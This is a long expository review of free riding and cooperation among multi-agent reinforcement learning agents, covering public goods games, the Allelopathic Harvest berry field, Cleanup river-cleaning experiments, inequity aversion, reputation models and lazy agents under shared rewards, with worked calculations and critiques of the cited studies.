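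These agents would fail the retraining test, because one that learned accurately against the other four would contribute less and earn slightly more reward. Faulty learning can therefore lead agents to contribute, or to stay idle, when the opposite would earn them more. A designer who took the 85% as evidence of sound incentives could see contributions fall after switching to better learners.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes agents that see whether contributors or free riders are more common around them. Cooperation appeared among these agents at a much lower multiplier than among agents that imitate successful neighbours. As the multiplier rose, cooperation jumped from none to a moderate level, then jumped again to a high one. Far-sighted agents that explored little were more likely to reciprocate cooperation. In the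 experiments by Mintz and Fu, a low discount factor was beneficial instead, but those learners were stateless. They could not reward others for cooperating, so foresight gave them no reason to contribute.

Herings, Michaelides and Seel (2026), in *Algorithmic Learning in Local and Global Public Goods Games*, tested directly whether Q-learners' strategies survive attempts to exploit them. An agent's reward depends on everybody's contributions in the global game, and only on its neighbours' contributions in the local game. The weakest of the three tests requires that no agent can gain by departing from its strategy once. The next requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium among the kind of strategies the paper allows. The strictest applies the same requirement after every possible history, including those the agents' usual play would never produce.

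The learners typically contributed if others did and punished shortfalls moderately. Cooperation was higher in the global game, where the agents coordinated on these strategies more easily. A moderate share of runs of the global game ended in a Nash equilibrium, so each agent's contributions were in its own interest given the others' strategies. Almost no runs of either game passed the strictest test, and many runs of the local game failed even the weakest.

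In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in the All-or-Nothing Public Goods game on Networks*, Meylahn (2025) found the opposite, that agents contributed less in denser networks. The type of good may explain the difference, because an all-or-nothing good is probably harder to secure when more neighbours have to contribute.

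## A berry-planting experiment in which agents with one goal stop short of it

The berry field that Köster and colleagues built is much harder to learn than these repeated games, because its agents must discover what planting does by trial and error. They named it Allelopathic Harvest, after plants that suppress their neighbours. It has 685 plants on a grid of 50 by 30 squares. Each episode normally starts with 137 unripe plants in each of five colours and lasts 8,000 steps.

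An agent eats a ripe berry by walking over it, after which the plant is unripe again. The agent can also fire a planting beam that turns an unripe plant into any colour it chooses. The chance that a plant ripens on each step depends on how many plants in the whole field share its colour, and this chance rises more and more steeply as the colour spreads. The dominant share, the fraction of plants with the most common colour, therefore determines how well everyone can eat. It starts at 0.2 and reaches 1 when every plant has the same colour.

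The 24 agents were independent learners, each with its own neural network. Each agent saw a window of 11 by 11 squares, mostly in front of it. It could move, turn, plant, and fire a zapping beam that removed another agent from the game for 200 steps. The discount factor was 0.99, so the effective horizon was little more than 1% of an episode.

### One taste, two starting fields

Köster and colleagues trained agents in four settings, which differ in how the field starts and in whether the agents prefer the same colour.

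| Field at the start | Agents' tastes | Source of conflict | Berries eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour | All the same | None | Maximum |
| One colour | Four groups of six | Some earn less per berry | Maximum |
| Five colours | All the same | Free riding | Fewer |
| Five colours | Four groups of six | Free riding and the start-up problem | Fewest |

The most important comparison is between the first and third settings, in which all 24 agents preferred yellow. Those that started in a yellow field had no reason to plant, so their harvest shows how much the field can provide. Those that started with five colours learned to spread one of them but stopped near a dominant share of 0.58, or about 397 of the 685 plants. Because they all preferred the same colour, disagreement cannot explain why they ate less than the first group.

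Finishing the field would have taken 288 more replantings, or 12 per agent. Even if each replanting took 20 steps, including the walk, each agent would have needed only 240 of the 8,000 steps.

Köster and colleagues measured the figure of 0.58 in simulations rather than deriving it from what agents gain and lose by planting. They define it as the expected dominant share over all the states the agents pass through, which would include the climb from 0.2 at the start of each episode. The agents may therefore stop planting at a somewhat higher share. If the climb took a quarter of the episode and planting then stopped, an average of 0.58 would mean that it stopped at about 0.63.

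In the second setting, the agents had four different tastes but started in a yellow field. They learned to leave the field yellow and ate as many berries as the agents that all preferred yellow, although those with other tastes earned a reward of 1 per berry instead of 2.

Köster and colleagues also put 24 agents that all preferred red into a yellow field. Every one of them would have earned twice as much per berry in a red field, yet they made little effort to create one. This is a failure to reach a shared goal too, but it comes from the start-up problem. Suppose for simplicity that a plant's chance of ripening is proportional to its colour's share. If a fraction x of the field is red and the rest yellow, the agents' total reward, compared with what they had at the start, is

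(1 − x)² + 2x².

The agents' reward drops by a third by the time a third of the plants are red, and it doesn't recover until two thirds are. Beyond that point the agents earn more than they did at the start, and their reward has doubled when all the plants are red (x = 1). The drop would be deeper in the actual field, where ripening is steeper.

### Agreeing on a colour

The fourth setting, with five colours and four equal groups, gave the worst results. The groups replanted one another's bushes and zapped more, and no colour became much more common than the others. Köster and colleagues then varied the size of the largest group and divided the remaining agents equally among the other three tastes. When the largest group was small, agents hardly ever planted the most common colour. Above a certain size, this planting increased rapidly until the field reached the same incomplete state as in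 the one-taste setting. A large group was necessary but not sufficient, since in some runs with one the planting still failed to get started.

Agents could also learn to plant a colour that was not their favourite. In a longer run with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents, every group first planted its own favourite. The red group was the largest, though still less than half of the population. Red gradually spread as the blue group, and later the yellow group, learned to plant it too. For these agents a red berry was worth only half as much as a favourite one, but red berries ripened much faster. Total planting fell throughout the run, probably because the agents overwrote one another's work less.

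Such conventions formed over many episodes and did not adjust within one. Köster and colleagues tested this by drawing the 24 players for each episode from a pool of 12 networks with different preferences. Sometimes the players drawn strongly favoured one colour overall, but the agents did not learn to switch to the current group's preferred colour.

Two further experiments bear on what gets a colour started. In the first, three groups of eight competed. Every member of two groups valued their favourite berry at 3, while values in the third group ranged from 2 to 5 and averaged 3. The uniform groups did better at spreading their colour, although theories of critical mass suggest that the keenest members of the mixed group might go first and draw the others in. This result comes from only six runs in one environment, but it suggests that a few enthusiasts are not much help when a colour needs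 many planters at once. In the second experiment, which had four groups of equal size, the researchers made one colour brighter. That colour spread, so an arbitrary difference was enough to break the tie.

The agents also settled on one colour more thoroughly when Köster and colleagues disabled the zapping beam. Agents can use the beam to punish those who plant the wrong colour or to keep rivals away from berries. A zapped agent cannot plant for 200 steps, so zapping reduces the labour available for the public good. Agents zapped more when walls split the field into four quarters, which made it harder to get away from one another. The experiment does not show which of these effects mattered most. It also does not show that punishment is always harmful here, since Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, reduced free riding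 in the same environment with agents that learn norms from punishment.

From all these runs, Köster and colleagues conclude that the field has at least 11 stable states. In one, no colour is much more common than the others. In five, one for each colour, the dominant colour's share is about 0.58. The last five are the uniform fields, which agents maintained when they started there but did not reach from most other starting points.

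### Why a finished field stays finished

Köster and colleagues prove that a uniform field is a Nash equilibrium even if some agents prefer another colour, as long as the preference isn't too strong. If the field is yellow, an agent that prefers red has to weigh the red berries it would gain by replanting against the yellow ones it would lose.

Let F(x) be the chance that a plant ripens when its colour has a share x of the field. Let δ be the small share that one agent can replant by itself, and let t be the number of yellow berries that one red berry is worth to it. According to the proof, replanting does not pay if

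t < (F(1) − F(1 − δ)) / F(δ).

The top of the fraction is how much ripening slows among the yellow plants, and the bottom is the ripening chance of the new red ones. Because F rises more and more steeply, removing a few plants from a common colour reduces ripening more than adding them to a rare colour increases it. The fraction is therefore greater than 1, and can be much greater when δ is small. In most of the experiments t was 2, so an agent would have needed a far stronger preference for red to make replanting worthwhile.

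The proof has a gap because it compares ripening chances rather than how much the replanting agent gets to eat. All 24 agents share the loss of yellow berries, but the replanting agent might eat most of the red ones itself. In a field with 16 agents, where t is 2 and ripening is proportional to a colour's share, an agent that could keep its red patch to itself would gain once the patch covered about 6% of the field. If all the agents ate from the patch equally, it would have to cover two thirds. Small patches are much less productive when ripening rises more steeply with a colour's share, so the gap probably did not matter in the original field, where agents with other tastes did learn to leave the yellow plants alone. The gap makes no difference to agents that all prefer the field's colour.

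Köster and colleagues describe a free rider as an agent that eats berries but never plants while the field is unfinished. Once the field is finished, the same behaviour counts as cooperating, because plants keep their colour until an agent changes it and the field needs no upkeep. Free riding can therefore prevent the agents from completing this public good, but not from keeping it once it is complete.

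### What one more bush is worth

The agents stop near a dominant share of 0.58, which is odd for an accelerating good. Köster and colleagues attribute this to the time planting takes, and report that beyond a certain ripening rate an agent's own benefit from planting no longer outweighs the harvest it gives up. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why planting is worthwhile at a share of, say, 0.4 but not at 0.6.

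This question cannot be answered from the paper's printed ripening formula, which must contain an error. The formula gives a probability greater than 1 once a colour has 49 plants, and every colour starts with 137.

A simpler version of the environment does allow a calculation. It appeared in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which introduced a collection of environments for testing agents among unfamiliar partners. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes an updated release. The simpler version has 16 agents, 348 plants in three colours, and episodes of 2,000 steps. On each step, an unripe plant ripens with a probability of 0.000005 times the number of plants of its colour. Total output still accelerates as one colour spreads, because more plants have the higher probability of ripening.

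At a dominant share of 0.58, with the rest split evenly, there are 202 plants of the common colour and 73 of each of the others. If nearly all of them are unripe, the number of berries that ripen per step is

0.000005 × (202² + 73² + 73²) ≈ 0.257,

or about 0.016 for each of the 16 agents. Replanting one more bush in the common colour changes 202 to 203 and one of the 73s to 72, which adds about 0.0013 berries per step. The planter gets a sixteenth of that. Its share comes to 0.008 berries over 100 steps and 0.08 over 1,000. To plant, it gives up one step of average harvesting, which is worth 0.016.

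A planter needs 198 steps to recover the reward it loses by planting, while the 16 agents together recover it in about 12. An agent with an effective horizon of 100 steps (γ = 0.99) would recover only half of that loss, and one with a horizon of 1,000 steps (γ = 0.999) would recover it five times over. The experiment is therefore a free-rider problem at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.999, where each agent would gain by planting even if nobody else did.

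The calculation assumes that all agents eat equally and that planting takes a single step. Walking to a suitable bush would mean giving up more harvest, while an agent with nothing ripe nearby gives up less than an average step's harvest. The documentation of a recent port, *Allelopathic Harvest Open*, also mentions a countdown before a plant can ripen. A short countdown would hardly matter, because a plant of the common colour takes about 990 steps on average to ripen at this share.

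The same calculation works for other shares. The fourth column of the table counts all berries equally. The last column assumes that every agent prefers the common colour, so berries of that colour are worth 2 and the others 1.

| Dominant share | Planter's gain over 100 steps (berries) | Harvest given up in one step (berries) | Steps to recover the cost | Steps if the common colour is worth double |
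|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.0001 | 0.013 | about 20,000 | 229 |
| 0.50 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 258 | 144 |
| 0.58 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 198 | 139 |
| 0.80 | 0.015 | 0.025 | 163 | 150 |
| 0.99 | 0.021 | 0.037 | 173 | 172 |

Planting is not worthwhile in any row with a horizon of 100 steps, but it is worthwhile in every row with a horizon of 1,000 steps and a shared taste. The harvest that a planter gives up grows as the field improves, as the explanation of Köster and colleagues requires, but the benefit of planting grows at a similar rate. The calculation can therefore explain why impatient agents would not finish the field, but not why they would plant until 0.58 and then stop. Steeper ripening in the original field may have made early planting worthwhile there.

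In this version, going from an even mix to a share of 0.58 takes 37% of the necessary replanting but brings only 14% of the possible increase in output. Most of the increase would come from the replanting that the agents leave undone.

### Possible reasons for stopping

The easiest explanation to rule out is that agents have too few bushes left to replant. In the original field, an agent's window contains about 55 plants on average. At a dominant share of 0.58, roughly 23 of them have the wrong colour, so an agent seldom has to search for one. It can also easily tell which colour is most common, since it sees about 32 plants of that colour and only 6 of each of the others. Searching would start to slow agents down noticeably at a share of about 0.98, when only one plant in the window still needs replanting. These averages could be misleading if the remaining colours were clustered in a few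 places far from where most of the agents eat.

The explanation that time is better spent eating is more plausible, but in a slightly different form from the one in the table. An agent in a poor field often has nothing ripe within reach, so it gives up very little by planting, whereas in a rich field there is nearly always a berry a few steps away. The number of berries an agent gives up by planting could therefore rise much faster than the average harvest. The limit on how fast an agent can eat may also have made another bush less valuable, although agents had not fully reached that limit at 0.58, since those in the uniform field ate more.

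The short horizon probably matters too, because an agent that plants early in an episode could benefit for thousands of steps, but most of those steps hardly count at γ = 0.99. Köster and colleagues don't report runs with other discount factors, so their experiment can't separate the effects of impatience and free riding.

It is hard to rule out that the agents had not finished learning. Over 100 steps in the simpler field at 0.58, an agent eats 1.6 berries on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 if berries turn up at random. Replanting one bush raises that average by 0.008. To detect that difference at twice its standard error, the agent would need about 195,000 trials with the extra bush and as many without. This figure overstates the difficulty, because replanting ten bushes at a time would reduce it to fewer than 2,000 and a neural network can generalise from similar situations.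 Still, Köster and colleagues usually trained for 10 million steps, a length they call arbitrary, whereas Agapiou and colleagues later trained each agent for a billion.

Köster and colleagues do not report a best-response check, which could settle much of this. The check would retrain one agent against 23 frozen partners in a field that had stopped near 0.58. If the retrained agent did not gain by planting more, repeating the test at γ = 0.999 would show whether patience alone was enough to make planting worthwhile. Starting groups at a share of 0.8 would also help. If the agents finished the field from there, that would suggest something particular to the middle of the range had held them back, whereas if they ate and left the share at 0.8, that would support the explanation based on time.

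Without such a check, free riding is a reasonable but unproven explanation of the result. The group would clearly have gained from more planting, but that an individual agent would have lost by planting more is inferred from how the agents behaved.

### Farming agents in 2026

More recent evidence on patience and group size comes from a different planting environment. In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents*, Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026) trained independent learners on a 30-by-30 grid with three kinds of plant. The most nutritious plant was rare because a useless weed crowded it out. A third plant grew wild and gave a small reward without any work. Agents could sow, carry water, remove weeds and protect plants, and each action carried a small penalty.

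Four agents learned to farm when wild food was scarce and the discount factor γ was 0.999. They watered and weeded around the good plant, moved about less and largely gave up foraging. When wild food was plentiful, they kept foraging even though farming could have earned them more reward. With a low discount factor, they did not farm even when wild food was scarce. Both results fit the berry calculation, in which planting isn't worthwhile if the horizon is short or agents can gain more by spending the time on something else. However, Hamon and colleagues suggest that plentiful wild food keeps agents from discovering farming, which would make the problem one of learning rather than incentives.

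Farming also failed to appear in groups of more than about five. Letting agents keep their positions from one episode to the next raised the limit to about ten. Hamon and colleagues blame cheaters, which eat the crop without working for it. That is plausible, but they measured watering and weeding by the most active agent in each group, and in larger groups even that agent did little. Cheaters therefore had hardly any crop to eat, and the result is closer to a public good that nobody supplies than to one that a few agents supply for the rest. Larger groups on the same grid may also eat the good plants before they can spread.

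In a further experiment, agents that earned enough produced copies with the same policy, and agents that earned too little disappeared. Farming then persisted as the group grew to the maximum of 32 agents. Agents that only ate could also produce copies, but farming groups had more food and so produced more of them.

When Hamon and colleagues gradually made wild food scarce, the agents took up farming, and they kept farming as wild food gradually became plentiful again. As with the agents that preferred red but left a yellow field yellow, the outcome depended on the group's earlier behavior as well as on what would now bring the most reward.

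### The berry field as a contest

Since 2021, researchers have mostly used Allelopathic Harvest to test how well agents perform with unfamiliar agents. In the version that Agapiou and colleagues describe, eight agents prefer red and eight prefer green by default, so a field that stays mixed may reflect disagreement as much as free riding. Punishment is also more severe than in the original. A first zap freezes an agent for 25 steps, and a second one soon afterwards removes it for another 25 and deducts 10 points, equal to the reward for eating five of its favourite berries.

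*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition that used this field and three other environments. The organisers mixed each team's agents with unfamiliar ones in 51 new scenarios and ranked the teams by the average reward of their own agents. Eight of the 23 finalists beat the best earlier method overall.

The winning team did not use learning. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, its agents followed a hand-written rule in the berry field. They went to the nearest ripe berry, and only if they saw none did they turn the nearest bush of another colour red. The agents give up little food by planting this way, because they plant when they have nothing to eat. But as the field improves, they see ripe berries more often and plant less, so even under this rule planting would slow before the work was finished.

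Other teams changed the incentives. One gave its agents a point for each bush they turned red and took away a point for any other colour. Another chose red in advance and rewarded planting it, because it found that agents with a limited view had trouble identifying the dominant colour and agreeing on what to plant. Both teams rewarded agents directly for contributing, so neither tested whether planting would have been worthwhile for the berries alone.

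Trivedi and colleagues analysed eight submissions in detail and estimated that all eight had low ability in the berry field. The best of the eight in that environment came from a team that did poorly overall. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the contest in *Beyond the high score* and found that much of the leading entries' advantage came from scenarios that did not require cooperation. They did not model the four environments separately, so their results cannot show whether newer agents free ride less in the berry field than agents from 2020 did.

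## River-cleaning experiments, where the good needs constant upkeep

A finished berry field keeps feeding everyone without further work, but many public goods wear out. Researchers usually study these with Cleanup, a river-cleaning game that Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2018. Five agents share a map with an orchard on one side and a river on the other, and an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and starts with an empty orchard and so much waste in the river that no apples can grow.

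To clean the river, an agent has to walk to it and fire a cleaning beam at the waste, which earns no reward. Once enough waste is gone, apples start growing in the orchard, and they regrow faster as the river gets cleaner. A new piece of waste arrives with probability one half on every step. Each agent sees only the 15 by 15 area of squares around it. Agents can also fine one another, which lowers the reward of the agent that imposes the fine by 1 and the target's by 50.

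An agent cannot clean and eat at the same time, because the river and the orchard are in different places. While one agent cleans, the others eat the apples its work produces, so a cleaner tends to get less than an equal share of the benefit. In the token game, by contrast, every player gets the same share of the pot.

### A good that decays

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, give the exact rule for their version of the game. On each step, the chance that an apple regrows is

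0.03 × (1 − F/0.32),

where F is the fraction of the river that waste covers. The chance is 3% when the river is clean and zero once waste covers 32% of it.

Suppose a clean river has 100 squares. If everyone stops cleaning it, 32 pieces of waste arrive in about 64 steps and the apples stop growing. Free riding can therefore ruin the good at any time. Guo and colleagues found that language models shared the cleaning at first but left it to fewer and fewer agents in later trials.

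The amount of upkeep does not depend on how clean the river is. Waste arrives at the same rate whether it covers 5% of the river or 30%, so holding either level means removing one piece every two steps. Yet apples grow more than 13 times as fast at 5%. A group that cleans at all should therefore clean thoroughly at the start and then keep up. A group that removes four pieces every ten steps instead of five will lose nearly all its apples after about 320 steps. (Cleaning is probably easier in a dirtier river, where there is more waste to hit, so the real drop should be less abrupt.)

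Upkeep also has advantages for a group. Because the work never ends, agents can take turns, and a cleaner can punish free riders just by stopping, whereas agents that have finished a berry field have no work left to withhold. *Dynamic Free Riding with Irreversible Investments* showed that, in theory, patient agents also come closer to the best level of supply when the good wears out, but Battaglini and colleagues tested only a good that lasts forever.

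### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues first trained groups of five agents, each of which learned only from its own apples and fines. These groups failed to keep the river clean. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, report that similar agents ended with a total reward of about zero.

Free riding alone cannot explain a total of zero. When there are no apples, an agent gives up nothing by cleaning, so it would gain if it grew even a few apples and reached some before the others did. Hughes and colleagues suggest that agents in Cleanup learn to clean early in training. Later, each agent probably learns that it does better in the orchard while others clean. Once they have all learned this, no apples are left, so the agents get no reward from which to learn that cleaning is worthwhile. Free riding may therefore start the collapse,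 and faulty learning may then prevent the group from recovering.

The remedy that Hughes and colleagues tried came from a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike having either less or more than others. An agent i with reward rᵢ in a group of N learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over all the other agents j. The term with α penalises the agent for having less than others, which Hughes and colleagues loosely call envy. The term with β penalises it for having more, which they call guilt. The best results in their search came from α = 5 and β = 0.05.

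Agents in a Markov game rarely eat on the same step, so comparing their rewards step by step would mean little. Hughes and colleagues instead compared running totals, in which older rewards gradually fade. This also explains how a guilt weight as small as 0.05 can matter. Suppose the totals fade by 2.5% per step, the rate Wang and colleagues used, and an agent eats an apple every four steps. Its total is then about 10. If two of the other agents eat just as much and two clean and eat nothing, guilt costs the agent

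0.05/4 × (10 + 10) = 0.25 per step,

which cancels everything it earns from apples. If only one of the others were cleaning, guilt would cost half as much and free riding would still be worthwhile.

In Cleanup, groups of five agents with the guilt term earned much more than the baseline, and two agents in each group consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. Hughes and colleagues explain that the quickest way for an agent to reduce its guilt is to clean, because that grows apples for others to eat.

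Envy did not help. It gave cleaners a reason to fine free riders, but a fine does not make cleaning more attractive. In a companion game, Harvest, agents have to avoid stripping the apple patches bare. Envy worked better than guilt there because a well-timed fine can directly discourage overeating, and a single envious agent could police the whole group.

When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty, its benefit disappeared. They conclude that guilt helps partly because it penalises free riding immediately, before the river has filled with waste.

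The authors acknowledge that guilt works only if most of the group has it, because agents without it can exploit the others. The arithmetic above supports this, since guilt puts little pressure on an agent until several others are cleaning. These results are for agents from 2018, and researchers have since used inequity aversion mainly as a baseline for newer methods.

### People and agents at the same river

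McKee and colleagues had 120 people play Cleanup in 24 groups of five. Each group played seven rounds of about two minutes in an identifiable condition and seven in an anonymous one, and half of the groups started with the identifiable condition. In that condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each player had cleaned recently. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike, and each player saw only their own bar. Players earned money for their points.

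The researchers also trained 120 agents for each condition and tested them in groups of five. Each agent had its own network and learned from its apples and fines, minus a penalty for cleaning more or less than the group's average:

2.7 × (shortfall below the average) + 0.18 × (excess above the average).

The two weights varied slightly between agents. An agent that fell behind the others lost 15 times as much as one that was ahead by the same amount. McKee and colleagues interpret this as a concern for reputation. In the anonymous condition, the agents had only poor information about what the others had done.

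| Average per group and round | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territoriality score | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

People and agents played versions with different settings, so their points are not directly comparable. In both versions, groups cleaned and earned more when their members were identifiable. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, a later account of the same experiment, that anonymity "destroys" cooperation. That overstates the effect on people, who still cleaned 85% as much and earned 80% as many points when anonymous. Identifiability raised the agents' points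 by 78%, compared with 25% for people.

Reputation plausibly explains the human result. On a seven-point scale, players rated their concern about what others thought of their cleaning at 4.0 in the identifiable condition and 1.8 in the anonymous one. But the identifiable condition also gave them more information. A player who saw from the bars that nobody had cleaned lately might have gone to the river just to save the apples.

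### Did the groups take turns?

McKee and colleagues looked at whether groups shared the cleaning by dividing the river into territories or by taking turns. Both people and agents were less territorial and took turns more when they were identifiable. Groups that took turns more also earned more.

The turn-taking score is based on the order in which members enter the river. It is 0 if the same member makes every visit, and 1 if all four others go between one member's visits. A group can score well without a rota, since picking each visitor at random from the five members would give an average of about 0.59. The identifiable agents scored 0.75, clearly above chance. Identifiable people scored 0.62, hardly above chance, and anonymous people scored 0.58, about what chance would produce.

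The researchers also estimated that about 47% of the gain in points from identifiability came through turn-taking for the agents, and about 29% for the people. For the people, the turn-taking score may partly reflect how many members helped, because it falls when the same one or two do all the cleaning.

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues explain why agents would find turn-taking easier to learn than territories. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, apples soon become scarce unless another agent goes to clean, so the cleaner's return is a reliable signal that it is time to clean. Agents moving at random are very unlikely to discover territories, because all five would have to stay in separate parts of the river long enough to benefit.

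### More greed than fear

McKee and colleagues also used the human data to examine what kind of game Cleanup is. They compared how many apples players ate in groups with different numbers of contributors, as in a Schelling diagram, and counted a player as a contributor in a round if the player cleaned for at least 76 steps.

| Situation | Apples eaten by the player |
|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 110 |
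| The player is the only contributor | 150 |
| All five contribute | 372 |
| The player is the only one who does not contribute | 466 |

Players had some apples even when nobody contributed, because each round began with a clean river and a full orchard. A lone contributor ate more than players in groups with no contributors, so greed could motivate free-riding but fear of being the only contributor could not. This makes the game more like chicken than the prisoner's dilemma. One would therefore expect some self-interested agents to clean, but as few as possible.

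Two further estimates show that the players were close to their stopping point. Within a group, players ate about 0.97 fewer apples for each extra step they cleaned. Across groups, each member ate 3.69 more apples for every extra step that the group's average member cleaned. If one player cleans for one more step, the group's average rises by a fifth of a step, which gives every member 0.74 more apples. That player also moves 0.8 of a step further above the average, which reduces their own total by 0.78 apples. Overall, the player loses about 0.04 apples, while the group as a whole gains 3.7.

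This is roughly what the stopping rule predicts for self-interested players. But the estimates are only correlations, and groups that cleaned more may also have been more skilled at the game, which would make cleaning look more valuable than it was.

### One cleaner and one free rider

Two-agent groups show the pattern of chicken much more clearly. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents in a harder Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time. (The paper came out in July 2026, but it is typeset for a 2022 conference and compares its method with older ones.) They measured how evenly the agents shared the work with a "mutual" score:

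M = 1 − Σ|Lᵢ − Lⱼ| / (2(N − 1) × ΣLᵢ),

where Lᵢ is how often agent i fires the cleaning beam, and the first sum counts every pair of agents twice. With two agents, M is just twice the smaller agent's share of the cleaning. It is 0 if one agent does everything and 1 if they do half each.

The new method adds two settings to each agent's objective. The first weights both agents' future rewards, and the second lowers the value of an uneven split. In Cleanup, each agent gives its own reward a weight of 0.3 and the other agent's a weight of 0.7. The table shows averages over ten training runs per method.

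| What each agent learned from | Runs in which both cleaned | Mutual score | Cleaning actions per episode | Pair's total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0 of 10 | 0.0 | 180 | 120 |
| Average of both rewards | 0 of 10 | 0.0 | 280 | 180 |
| Own reward with inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.22 | 170 | 140 |
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.74 | 300 | 310 |

In every run with ordinary learners, one of the two agents did all the cleaning. With the new method, the agent that cleaned less did about 37% of the work on average. The advantage was smaller in the standard game, where the beam always worked and both agents cleaned in six of ten runs with the new method, compared with three of ten with inequity aversion.

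An agent that scores 0.0 is not necessarily free riding. The agents in the second row received a common reward, so neither was free riding. They had divided the labour, but not very well, and earned 180 together when 310 was possible. A better policy would have given both of them more reward, so the shortfall is a failure of learning.

The agents in the first row are better candidates for free riding. Judging by the average inequality of their rewards, the cleaner got only about 20 of the 120 points and its partner about 100, so the cleaner would certainly have earned more in its partner's place. But the partner may also have been earning less than it could. Under the new method, the two agents got roughly 190 and 120, both more than the free rider had earned. It is unclear whether the free rider could have gained by cleaning, because its partner might have responded by cleaning less. Retraining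 the free rider against a frozen partner would settle this.

Agents that shared the work earned far more reward than agents given a common reward, though they cleaned hardly any more. Perhaps one harvester cannot eat everything that grows, and one cleaner wastes shots on a river that is already fairly clean. The measure of cleaning counts every shot of the beam, including misses, so such waste would not show up in it.

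Wei and colleagues then varied the two settings separately. More altruism, meaning more weight on the other agent's reward, led to more cleaning and, up to a point, more even sharing. When agents gave almost no weight to their own reward, the work and the rewards became very uneven again. A stronger preference for fairness spread the cleaning more evenly but hardly changed the total amount.

Xu and colleagues found something similar in 2026 with seven agents. When all seven maximised the group's total reward, only two learned to harvest. The others cleaned or did nothing, and the group ate about 40 apples per episode. The researchers then had the agents maximise the sum of the logarithms of their expected returns. This makes going from one apple to two count as much as going from 20 to 40, so it is worth helping an agent that has almost nothing. These groups ate about 120 apples and shared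 them fairly evenly. They did better still when each agent gave the others' returns 0.7 times the weight of its own.

It isn't clear how much of the difference would remain with more training. Xu and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps in episodes of only 100 steps, whereas McKee and colleagues trained each agent for 100 million steps. The group that maximised total reward may have needed longer to find a better arrangement.

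### Preferences that the designer supplies

One objection to most of these experiments is that the agents clean because a designer has changed their rewards. When designers give agents guilt or a concern for reputation, for example, they make free riding unpleasant. The results show which reward changes are enough to produce cleaning, but provide little evidence about whether self-interested agents would clean without them. Contracts and reward transfers, which researchers have also tested in Cleanup, change rewards too, but the agents can often decide whether to use them.

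Hughes and colleagues reply that they want to find out which individual traits lead to cooperation in groups, as fairness seems to among people. Training every agent on the group's reward would not answer that question. They add that the group's reward may be unavailable, for example because of privacy. The privacy objection also applies to their own method, because each agent sees a separate running total of every other agent's reward, which reveals more than the group's total would.

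Wang and colleagues tried evolving the agents' preferences instead. They trained a population of 50 agents, five of which played together in each episode. A small neural network turned the recent rewards of all five into an extra reward for each agent. Every so often, copies of the more successful networks, with small random changes, replaced the less successful ones.

When each agent had its own reward network and networks spread according to that agent's own success, random groups did no better in Cleanup than agents without any social preferences. Evolution had favoured selfish networks. Cooperation appeared when the researchers matched agents that cleaned a lot with one another, and also in random groups when all five players shared a reward network that spread according to the group's total reward. These random groups did as well as the agents with hand-made guilt. The networks that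 evolved for Cleanup were simple and mainly rewarded an agent when other agents received rewards.

This is a good answer to the objection that guilt was an arbitrary choice, but a designer still had to decide that networks should spread according to the group's success, or that cleaners should meet other cleaners. An engineer who controls all the agents can arrange either. If each agent has a different owner who cares only about that agent's reward, the relevant experiment is the first, in which the selfish networks won.

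The other difficulty is access to others' rewards. Wang and colleagues assume that agents know these perfectly, and suggest noisy or partly hidden signals as a next step. The reputation model avoids the problem by comparing how much agents clean, which others can often see, but it requires everyone to know in advance that cleaning is the behaviour that counts. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues accept this limitation. They suggest that agents might learn such a norm from one another's punishments, as in the work of Vinitsky and colleagues, if some process also removed norms that did not help the group.

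They also argue that the reputation penalty is best understood as a nudge that helps agents discover cleaning, because by the end of training it is small compared with what the agents earn from apples. But a small penalty can still keep the agents cleaning, just as a parking fine can deter drivers who never pay one. A direct test would be to remove the penalty after training, like a temporary bonus for planting, and see whether the agents went on cleaning as they continued to learn.

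## Agents that do nothing although all receive the same reward

A common reward removes the incentive to free ride, but an agent can still end up idle while its partner does nearly all the work. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) called such agents "lazy" in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. They trained pairs of agents in small mazes, where both agents received every point that either one scored. In some cases, only one of the two became active.

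### How an agent learns to stay out of the way

Sunehag and colleagues explain that one agent may learn a useful policy before the other does. The second agent can learn only by trying things out, but its early attempts get in the first agent's way and lower the team's reward, so it learns to do nothing. They compare this to a two-player football team that learns from the number of goals it scores. If one player has become the better shot, the team scores less when the other player shoots, so the weaker player learns not to shoot.

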